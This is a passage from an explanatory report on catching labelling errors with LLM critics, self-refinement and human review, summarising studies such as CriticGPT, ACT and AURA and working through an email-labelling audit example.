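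Most of this evidence concerns problems with long solutions. BoolQ is closer to labelling, since each answer is a yes or no about a short text. On BoolQ, revision lowered the accuracy of 20 of the 28 models Zhang tested.

Self-refinement lowered average accuracy under all five prompts that Zhang tested. The prompts ranged from a strong push to keep the answer to a strong push to change it, and 11 models revised the same first answers under each. Accuracy fell least when the prompt neutrally asked the model to double-check. When the prompts pushed for changes, the models turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

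Revising only selected answers may work better than revising all of them. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict whether a revision would help, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because it is unclear from the records whether every classifier was tested on fresh examples. The classifiers also need gold labels for training.

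Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025), in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, ran the full loop on labels. They used six datasets with two possible labels each. Three were fairly easy: fake news, Romanian satire and the safety of chatbot answers. The other three were harder, and on these they tested self-refinement for five rounds:

| Dataset | Question | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
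|---|---|---|---|
| Corona Sentiment | Is this post about COVID-19 positive or negative? | Slight gain | No gain |
| Green Patent | Does this patent concern green plastics? | Loss | No gain |
| Protein Structure | Does this molecule bind strongly to its target? | Loss | No gain |

In each round, the model labeled the item and gave its reasons. It was then prompted for "critique or praise" of that response, and it answered the first prompt again with the feedback included. If the feedback praised a wrong label, the model had a new argument for keeping it.

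GPT-4o lost accuracy on the protein task for a different reason than GPT-4 did on school mathematics. GPT-4 had few errors to correct, but GPT-4o started at about 55% accuracy, so nearly half its labels were wrong. For accuracy to fall from there, h must be at least 82% of g, which means GPT-4o was nearly as likely to spoil a correct label as to fix a wrong one. Its feedback therefore contained almost no information about which labels were wrong. Asano and colleagues conclude that self-refinement helps little where the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

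The paper's own method uses a second, much smaller model, rather than the LLM, to revise the labels. The LLM labels every item once, sorting them into a "positive" pile and a "negative" pile. The smaller model then learns to tell the piles apart and relabels every item. This produces two new piles, and the smaller model repeats the process for five rounds.

Ordinary training would teach the second model to copy the LLM's mistakes. Asano and colleagues avoid this by estimating what share of each pile is truly positive, for which they use 50 gold labels. Suppose half of all items are positive, and the true share is 90% in pile A and 10% in pile B. The model then learns by minimising

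0.56A₊ − 0.06A₋ − 0.06B₊ + 0.56B₋

Here A₊ is the average penalty the model would receive on pile A if every item there were positive, and A₋ is the average penalty if every item were negative. B₊ and B₋ are the same for pile B. On average, the two subtracted terms cancel the effect of items in the wrong pile. If the piles were perfectly sorted, both terms would be zero and this would be ordinary training.

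Accuracy rose over the rounds of refinement on all three hard datasets. On the sentiment and protein tasks, the method was less accurate than DeepSeek-R1 at first but more accurate by the end. It worked poorly when the initial labels were too inaccurate, as on fake news with a small model that was right about 60% of the time.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which had 50 gold labels while the self-refinement loop had only the examples in its prompt. Those 50 labels could also have been used to decide whether to run the loop at all. The correction also assumes that labelling errors are random. If the annotator labels every friendly complaint "not a complaint", the second model could learn that friendliness signals a satisfied customer, and the kettle email would stay mislabelled.

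A model can also revise the labelling instructions, but this has similar limits. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a model rewrote the definitions of 30 labels without human help, and labelling did not consistently improve. It improved more when the model based its revisions on experts' answers to questions about ambiguous cases. The critic that Dunivin and colleagues used on the Apache emails also relied on error types that people had identified.

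### How much depends on the critic

A loop can fail because the critique is wrong or because the reviser handles a good critique badly. To separate these causes, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, gave each of the pipeline's three jobs to a separate Qwen3 model. They varied one model's size at a time, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and kept the other two at 32 billion. The table shows the difference in score between the best and worst sizes after one round of critique and revision.

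| Task | Varying the annotator | Varying the critic | Varying the reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| Speeding up programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |

The size of the critic mattered least on every task, including a fifth one on completing stories, and the same was true of Google's Gemma 3 models. But even the smallest critic raised scores on the other four tasks by 4.6 to 11.1 points, compared with a reviser that worked without a critique. The first experiment by Jin and colleagues lacked this comparison. The result suggests that weak critiques can add something beyond a second attempt.

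One reason is that when the large critic was right, the small one was rarely misleading and just caught fewer mistakes. In one plan, a meeting with Ronald lasted 60 minutes instead of the required 75, and a meeting with Nancy started before she was free. The 0.6B critic caught only the first mistake, while the 32B critic caught both.

Small revisers did far more damage. In 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the final output was worse than the first draft. Yang, Harris and colleagues read 50 cases in which the 0.6B reviser had made things worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser changed correct parts of the draft while trying to apply it. The 32B reviser usually made only the necessary edits, and in the other nine cases it ignored the bad advice that the 0.6B reviser followed.

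Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained *CriticGen* to make critiques easier to act on. For each answer, it writes a set of criteria. Then, one criterion at a time, it scores the answer, explains the score, suggests a specific edit, and rewrites the answer. After rewriting, 73.2% of answers scored higher on the criterion in question, 20.1% scored the same and 6.7% scored lower.

Ordinary models did nearly as well as CriticGen. Qwen2.5-7B, which Du and colleagues trained to produce this version of CriticGen, improved 69.5% of the answers even without that training. Ministral-3-14B improved slightly more answers than CriticGen did, and Qwen2.5-32B made fewer answers worse.

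The structure of the critique seems to help. A smaller version of CriticGen improved 73.5% of answers when its training included both reasons and suggested edits, but only 60.5% without the reasons and 61.6% without the suggestions. It improved 62.4% when trained only to rewrite, so neither part of the critique helped without the other.

These shares can't substitute for g and h. An answer can score higher on clarity while its conclusion stays wrong. Du and colleagues also made sure their answers covered the whole range of quality, which left much more to improve than labels that are already 90% correct. GPT-5 wrote the examples that CriticGen learned from and then judged the results, so rewrites in GPT-5's style may have had an advantage.

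The finding that critic size matters little also applies poorly to the emails. When the task is planning a meeting or speeding up a program, a strong reviser can make up for a thin critique by solving part of the problem again. With only two labels, revising means switching to the other one. If the critic overlooks the faulty lid in the kettle email, a reviser that relies on the critique has no reason to change the label. If the critic objects to a correct label, a reviser that follows the critique will replace it with the wrong one.

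## Combining critics with human checking

The email critic does harm only because software acts on its verdicts. If staff read the 215 flagged emails and decide each label themselves, they correct 80 of the 100 errors, which leaves 20 instead of 155. If they read 215 emails at random, they would find only 21 or 22 errors, and they would have to read about 800 to find 80.

Reversing every label the critic flags would improve accuracy only if more than half the flags were correct, and only 37% are. The flags are still useful for choosing which emails staff should review, because a flagged email is nearly four times as likely to have a wrong label as a randomly chosen one (37% versus 10%). This arithmetic assumes that staff judge every email correctly, although human labels contain errors too.

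### Ranking labels by suspicion

If the critic only flags emails, staff can't tell which of the 215 to check first. With time for only 100, they would have to pick at random and would find about 37 errors. If the critic instead estimates the probability that each label is wrong, staff can start with the labels most likely to be wrong and stop when they run out of time. The last column below shows an invented example of such a ranking, in which checking 215 emails finds 80 errors, the same number as with plain flags.

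| Emails read | Errors found in random order | Errors found, most suspicious first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 30 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 215 | 21 or 22 | 80 |
| 500 | 50 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The first 50 emails yield three errors for every five read, and the last 500 yield one for every 71. These yields depend only on the order in which the critic ranks the emails. A critic that gave every wrong label a 0.3 probability of error and every correct label 0.2 would be badly calibrated but would still rank the emails perfectly.

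Lin and colleagues built their labelling pipeline, ACT (Annotation with Critical Thinking), on this idea. GPT-4o labels every item. A critic then reads the item and its label, reasons step by step, and gives a probability, to three decimal places, that the label is wrong. People check the labels whose probability is above a cut-off, which depends on how many they can review.

Lin and colleagues compared critics by the share of errors corrected, averaged over every possible checking budget. On a set of photographs of 196 car models, six critics scored from 53.2% to 70.9%. Checking in random order would score 50%, so the worst critic was hardly better than none.

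In the main experiments, people could check as many labels as GPT-4o had got wrong, the smallest budget that could fix every error. The table gives the number of errors found, calculated from the published counts. It leaves out the two largest datasets, whose counts don't quite match their sizes.

| Task | Labels checked | Random choice | GPT-4o as critic | Best other critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
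| Car models | 778 | 74 | 184 | 264 |
| Emotion in tweets | 586 | 106 | 284 | 287 |
| Irony in tweets | 967 | 327 | 376 | 512 |
| Yes-or-no questions about medical images | 283 | 85 | 160 | 170 |

The ranking always beat random choice, but on irony GPT-4o found only 49 more errors than chance would have. Even the best critics left 40% to 66% of the wrong labels in place.

Those leftover errors mattered less because Lin and colleagues wanted the labels for training other models. Models trained on GPT-4o's labels alone scored 2.9 to 10.2 percentage points below models trained on human labels. After people checked 10% to 34% of the labels, the gap was below 2 points on five of the six datasets and 3.3 points on the sixth, a set of clothing photographs. These gaps are slightly understated because each uses whichever of two training methods had the better test score.

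The saving also depends on the price of the critic. Lin and colleagues put the cost of human labelling for 50,000 images at $4,000. ACT would cost $600 with GPT-4o in both roles, but $2,500 when the critic is Qwen2.5-VL running on rented hardware.

A company that needs every label to be right gains less, because on most datasets people had to read every example to correct all the errors. Corrections rose quickly at first as the checking budget grew, then levelled off. Lin and colleagues advise measuring the annotator's error rate first and setting the budget somewhat above it. An extra 10% nearly closed the training gap on four of the six datasets.

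### Checking what the critic passed

Staff who read only the flagged emails learn that 80 were wrong, but not whether those are most of the errors. The 785 emails that the critic passed could contain 2 more errors, which would make its detection rate 98%, or 200 more, which would make it 29%.

Suppose staff instead check 100 flagged and 100 passed emails, choosing at random within each group. They would typically find about 37 wrong labels among the flagged emails and 2 or 3 among the passed ones. At those rates, there are about 80 wrong labels among all 215 flagged emails (37%) and about 20 among all 785 passed emails (2.5%). The critic therefore flagged about 80 of the 100 wrong labels, a detection rate of 80%. It also flagged 135 of the 900 correct labels, a false-alarm rate of 15%.

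The scaling is essential because half the sample is flagged, compared with about a fifth of the whole collection. Counting directly from the pooled 200 emails would inflate the detection rate to about 94% and the false-alarm rate to about 39%.

The general rule is to count each error found as one divided by the chance that staff would check that email. Staff could read all 215 flagged emails and one in ten of the passed ones, 294 in all, and count each error among the passed emails as ten. This would correct about 82 errors and estimate the original total to within about 26, with 95% confidence. A random sample of 294 from all the emails would estimate the total almost as precisely, to within about 29, but would correct only 29 errors.

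The detection rate is still uncertain because it depends on about two errors found among the passed emails. Staff would estimate it at 100% if they happened to find none, and at 62% if they found five. They can narrow that range only by reading more of the passed emails.

Lin and colleagues used the same weighting in one of their training methods. The more suspicious a label looked, the more likely the method was to select it for checking, and labels that were unlikely to be selected got more weight when they were. On average this gives the same result as checking everything, but a label with a tiny chance of selection gets a very large weight if it is picked. On the car photographs, a model trained this way scored 11.5%, compared with 86.0% for the simple cut-off. However, the cut-off never checks labels below it, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors remain. Giving every email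 at least a one-in-ten chance of being checked avoids both problems.

### Estimating errors in the next batch

With d and f in hand, the company can estimate the error rate of a new batch that nobody has checked, using the same formula as for misbehaviour in agent transcripts. The formula works because the critic's flags consist of the wrong labels it catches and its false alarms:

flagged share = ed + (1 − e)f = f + e(d − f)

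Solving for e gives

e = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

For the emails, this is (0.215 − 0.15) / 0.65, or 10%. Using the flagged share of 21.5% as the error rate would more than double that estimate. If the critic flagged 28% of the next batch, the estimate for that batch would be 20%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct the results of imperfect screening tests.

The estimate becomes more sensitive to errors in d or f when the two are close. The table compares the email critic with a much weaker one that flags 30% of wrong labels and 20% of correct ones. In both rows, the true error rate is 10% and the company has misjudged f by one percentage point.

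| Critic | Estimate if f is set 1 point too low | Estimate if f is right | Estimate if f is set 1 point too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.80, f = 0.15 | 11.4% | 10% | 8.6% |
| d = 0.30, f = 0.20 | 18.2% | 10% | 0% |

If d and f were equal, the critic would flag the same share of labels however many were wrong, and the formula would divide by zero. The formula can return a negative error rate when the critic flags a smaller share than f, which usually means that f has changed or the human sample was too small.

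The rates must also still apply to the new batch. In the earlier example, the critic detects 40% of the upgraded annotator's 50 wrong labels and flags 16.25% of all its labels. With the old rates, the formula gives an error rate of 1.9%, but the true rate is 5%. The company would think the upgrade had removed four-fifths of the errors, when it had removed half. It therefore needs a new human sample, including passed labels, whenever the annotator, critic, prompt or mix of emails changes.

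### Making each human check go further

In ACT, a human check corrects one label. In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) try to use each check to correct similar cases as well. The judges they study read a question and two answers and pick the better one. For each comparison, AURA estimates the probability that a person would agree with the judge and reverses the judge's choice when agreement looks unlikely.

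AURA starts with a reward model, a model trained to score answers as people would, and uses it to turn each comparison into a list of numbers, so that similar comparisons lie close together. A small network learns where the judge tends to go wrong from the cases people have checked. AURA then moves uncertain estimates towards those of reliable neighbours, sends some of the unresolved cases to people to check, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

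| Judge and task | Comparisons | Human checks | Judge's agreement with people | After AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, coding | 2,949 | 101 | 63.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 2,817 | 96 | 67.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | 8,884 | 279 | 53.7% | 77.7% |
| Mistral-7B, coding | 8,240 | 262 | 50.3% | 72.9% |

Simpler methods needed more labels and did worse. A random forest, a standard type of classifier, lowered agreement to 63.2% when given 590 checked comparisons for GPT-5.4 on coding.

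AURA's gain there amounts to about 97 comparisons. If the score includes the comparisons that people checked, some of the gain may come directly from their corrections, since 101 random comparisons would contain about 36 of the judge's errors. The gains for the two small judges are far too large to explain this way. Mistral's choices were barely better than chance, so they held little information to refine. The reward model may have supplied much of the improvement, since it had already learned from human preferences. Testing the reward model's choices on their own would help settle this, but the published baselines don't include them.

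Letting AURA choose which comparisons to check worked only slightly better than choosing them at random. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge on coding, agreement rose from 63.5% to 66.9% with AURA's choices and to 66.3% with random ones. The choice matters more in ACT, where checking a correct label improves nothing. A random sample is also convenient because it can be used to estimate d and f.

Spreading evidence between neighbours can make results worse. Without the step that controls how evidence spreads, AURA reversed more than 2,000 of Gemini's 2,820 choices and agreement fell to 53.4%. The full method also reduced accuracy in some simulations where the judge's right and wrong choices were hard to tell apart. A company using it would need to set aside some human-checked cases to test whether the corrections help.

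### CriticGPT and its reviewers

Two years earlier, the contractors who rated ChatGPT's code for training were missing bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes how OpenAI trained a critic, CriticGPT, to help them.

To train CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. It asked them to make sure that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and knowing where the bug was made their ratings more consistent. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* estimates that matching CriticGPT's detection of planted bugs without this training would have taken about 30 times as much computing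 power in the model's initial training.

Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include trivial or invented ones. OpenAI controlled this trade-off with a search that made the critic repeatedly quote a passage of the code and comment on it, generating 28 candidate critiques. The search picked the one with the highest total of its reward-model score and a bonus for each passage quoted. A larger bonus selected longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also invented more. The bonus therefore sets the trade-off much as the cut-off does in a suspicion ranking, and OpenAI did not know which setting would help its reviewers most.

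In the tests of teamwork, contractors began with CriticGPT's critique already filled in and could keep, edit, delete or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. Their critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of contractors working alone. The contractors mainly removed false alarms. Staff reading the 215 flagged emails would also mainly remove false alarms, and they would not catch the 20 errors that the critic passed because they never see them.

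OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the critic picking out worse answers, drawing attention to faults the contractors would have overlooked, or leading them to accept faults that weren't there.

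### When people see the AI's answer first

The danger of persuasion is clearest on items the AI gets wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The study, led by Sampura Research, used eight datasets covering tasks such as spotting an AI agent's unsafe plans, detecting deception and answering factual questions.

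Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. A third group worked with Gemini, which split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. This help differs from a critique of someone else's answer, but it also shows people a model's view before they decide.

At least three people rated each item in each condition. The table shows how often their most common answer was right. The middle column follows from the other published figures.

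| Condition | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, split by Sonnet's answers | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
| Alone, split by Gemini's answers | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected the model's errors far less often. Their answers became more like the model's, which helped when the model was right but made people much less useful as a check when it was wrong. On unsafe agent plans, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's, while their accuracy on safe plans rose.

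People often missed the right answer even when it was on the list. On the deception dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of those who chose from the list picked the right one. The screen did not show Sonnet's ranking, so they could not have been following it. Gemini left people little to work out for themselves. On questions about culture, it had already answered 96% of the smaller questions.

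These figures don't prove that the help caused the drop. Shi, Christ and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study, and their records don't show that people were assigned at random. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the results don't show which kind was worse. On one set of factual questions, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's help. Sonnet had no web search for those questions, and some of the unaided people may have looked up the answers.

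*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) makes a causal effect more plausible. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered hard questions designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong, and they could always decline to answer. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes reduced the effect but did not remove it. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments measure the harm from bad advice but not the benefit of good advice.

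In the email audit, this kind of deference would bring back some of the errors that human review is supposed to prevent. If staff accept a fifth of the critic's 135 false alarms, they introduce 27 errors, which raises the total from 20 to 47. If they accept every flag, they end up with 155 errors, the same number as the software.

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) examined a different kind of checking, in which teams assessed whether social science findings could be reproduced. Teams led by people with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams working without AI.

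### Keeping the two judgements separate

People and models make different enough mistakes that combining them is worthwhile. In Shi, Christ and colleagues' study, the groups working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse on 15.5%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would score 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. On held-out items, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors, so a person was a more independent check than a second model.

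It is hard to know whether to trust the person or the model on a given answer. The team tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best-scoring selection rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below using only the person or only the model, whichever was more accurate. Sonnet's stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, where chance would give 50%. If a rule sends only low-confidence answers to people, they will not check the mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

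A suspicion ranking has the same weakness. If the critic gives friendly emails almost no chance of being complaints, it will rank the kettle email near the bottom, where only a random check is likely to reach it.

What staff see of the critic's work, and when, may matter as much as which emails they read. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier fact-checking research, which found that simply showing people a model's output was often ineffective. Shi, Christ and colleagues report that people in that research relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. They also suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing any advice, though they did not test this.

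Staff could first label each email using only its text and the company's definition, before seeing the passage that the critic relied on, such as the sentence about the faulty lid. They should also receive a mix of passed and flagged emails, so that they can't infer the critic's verdict from the fact that an email reached them.
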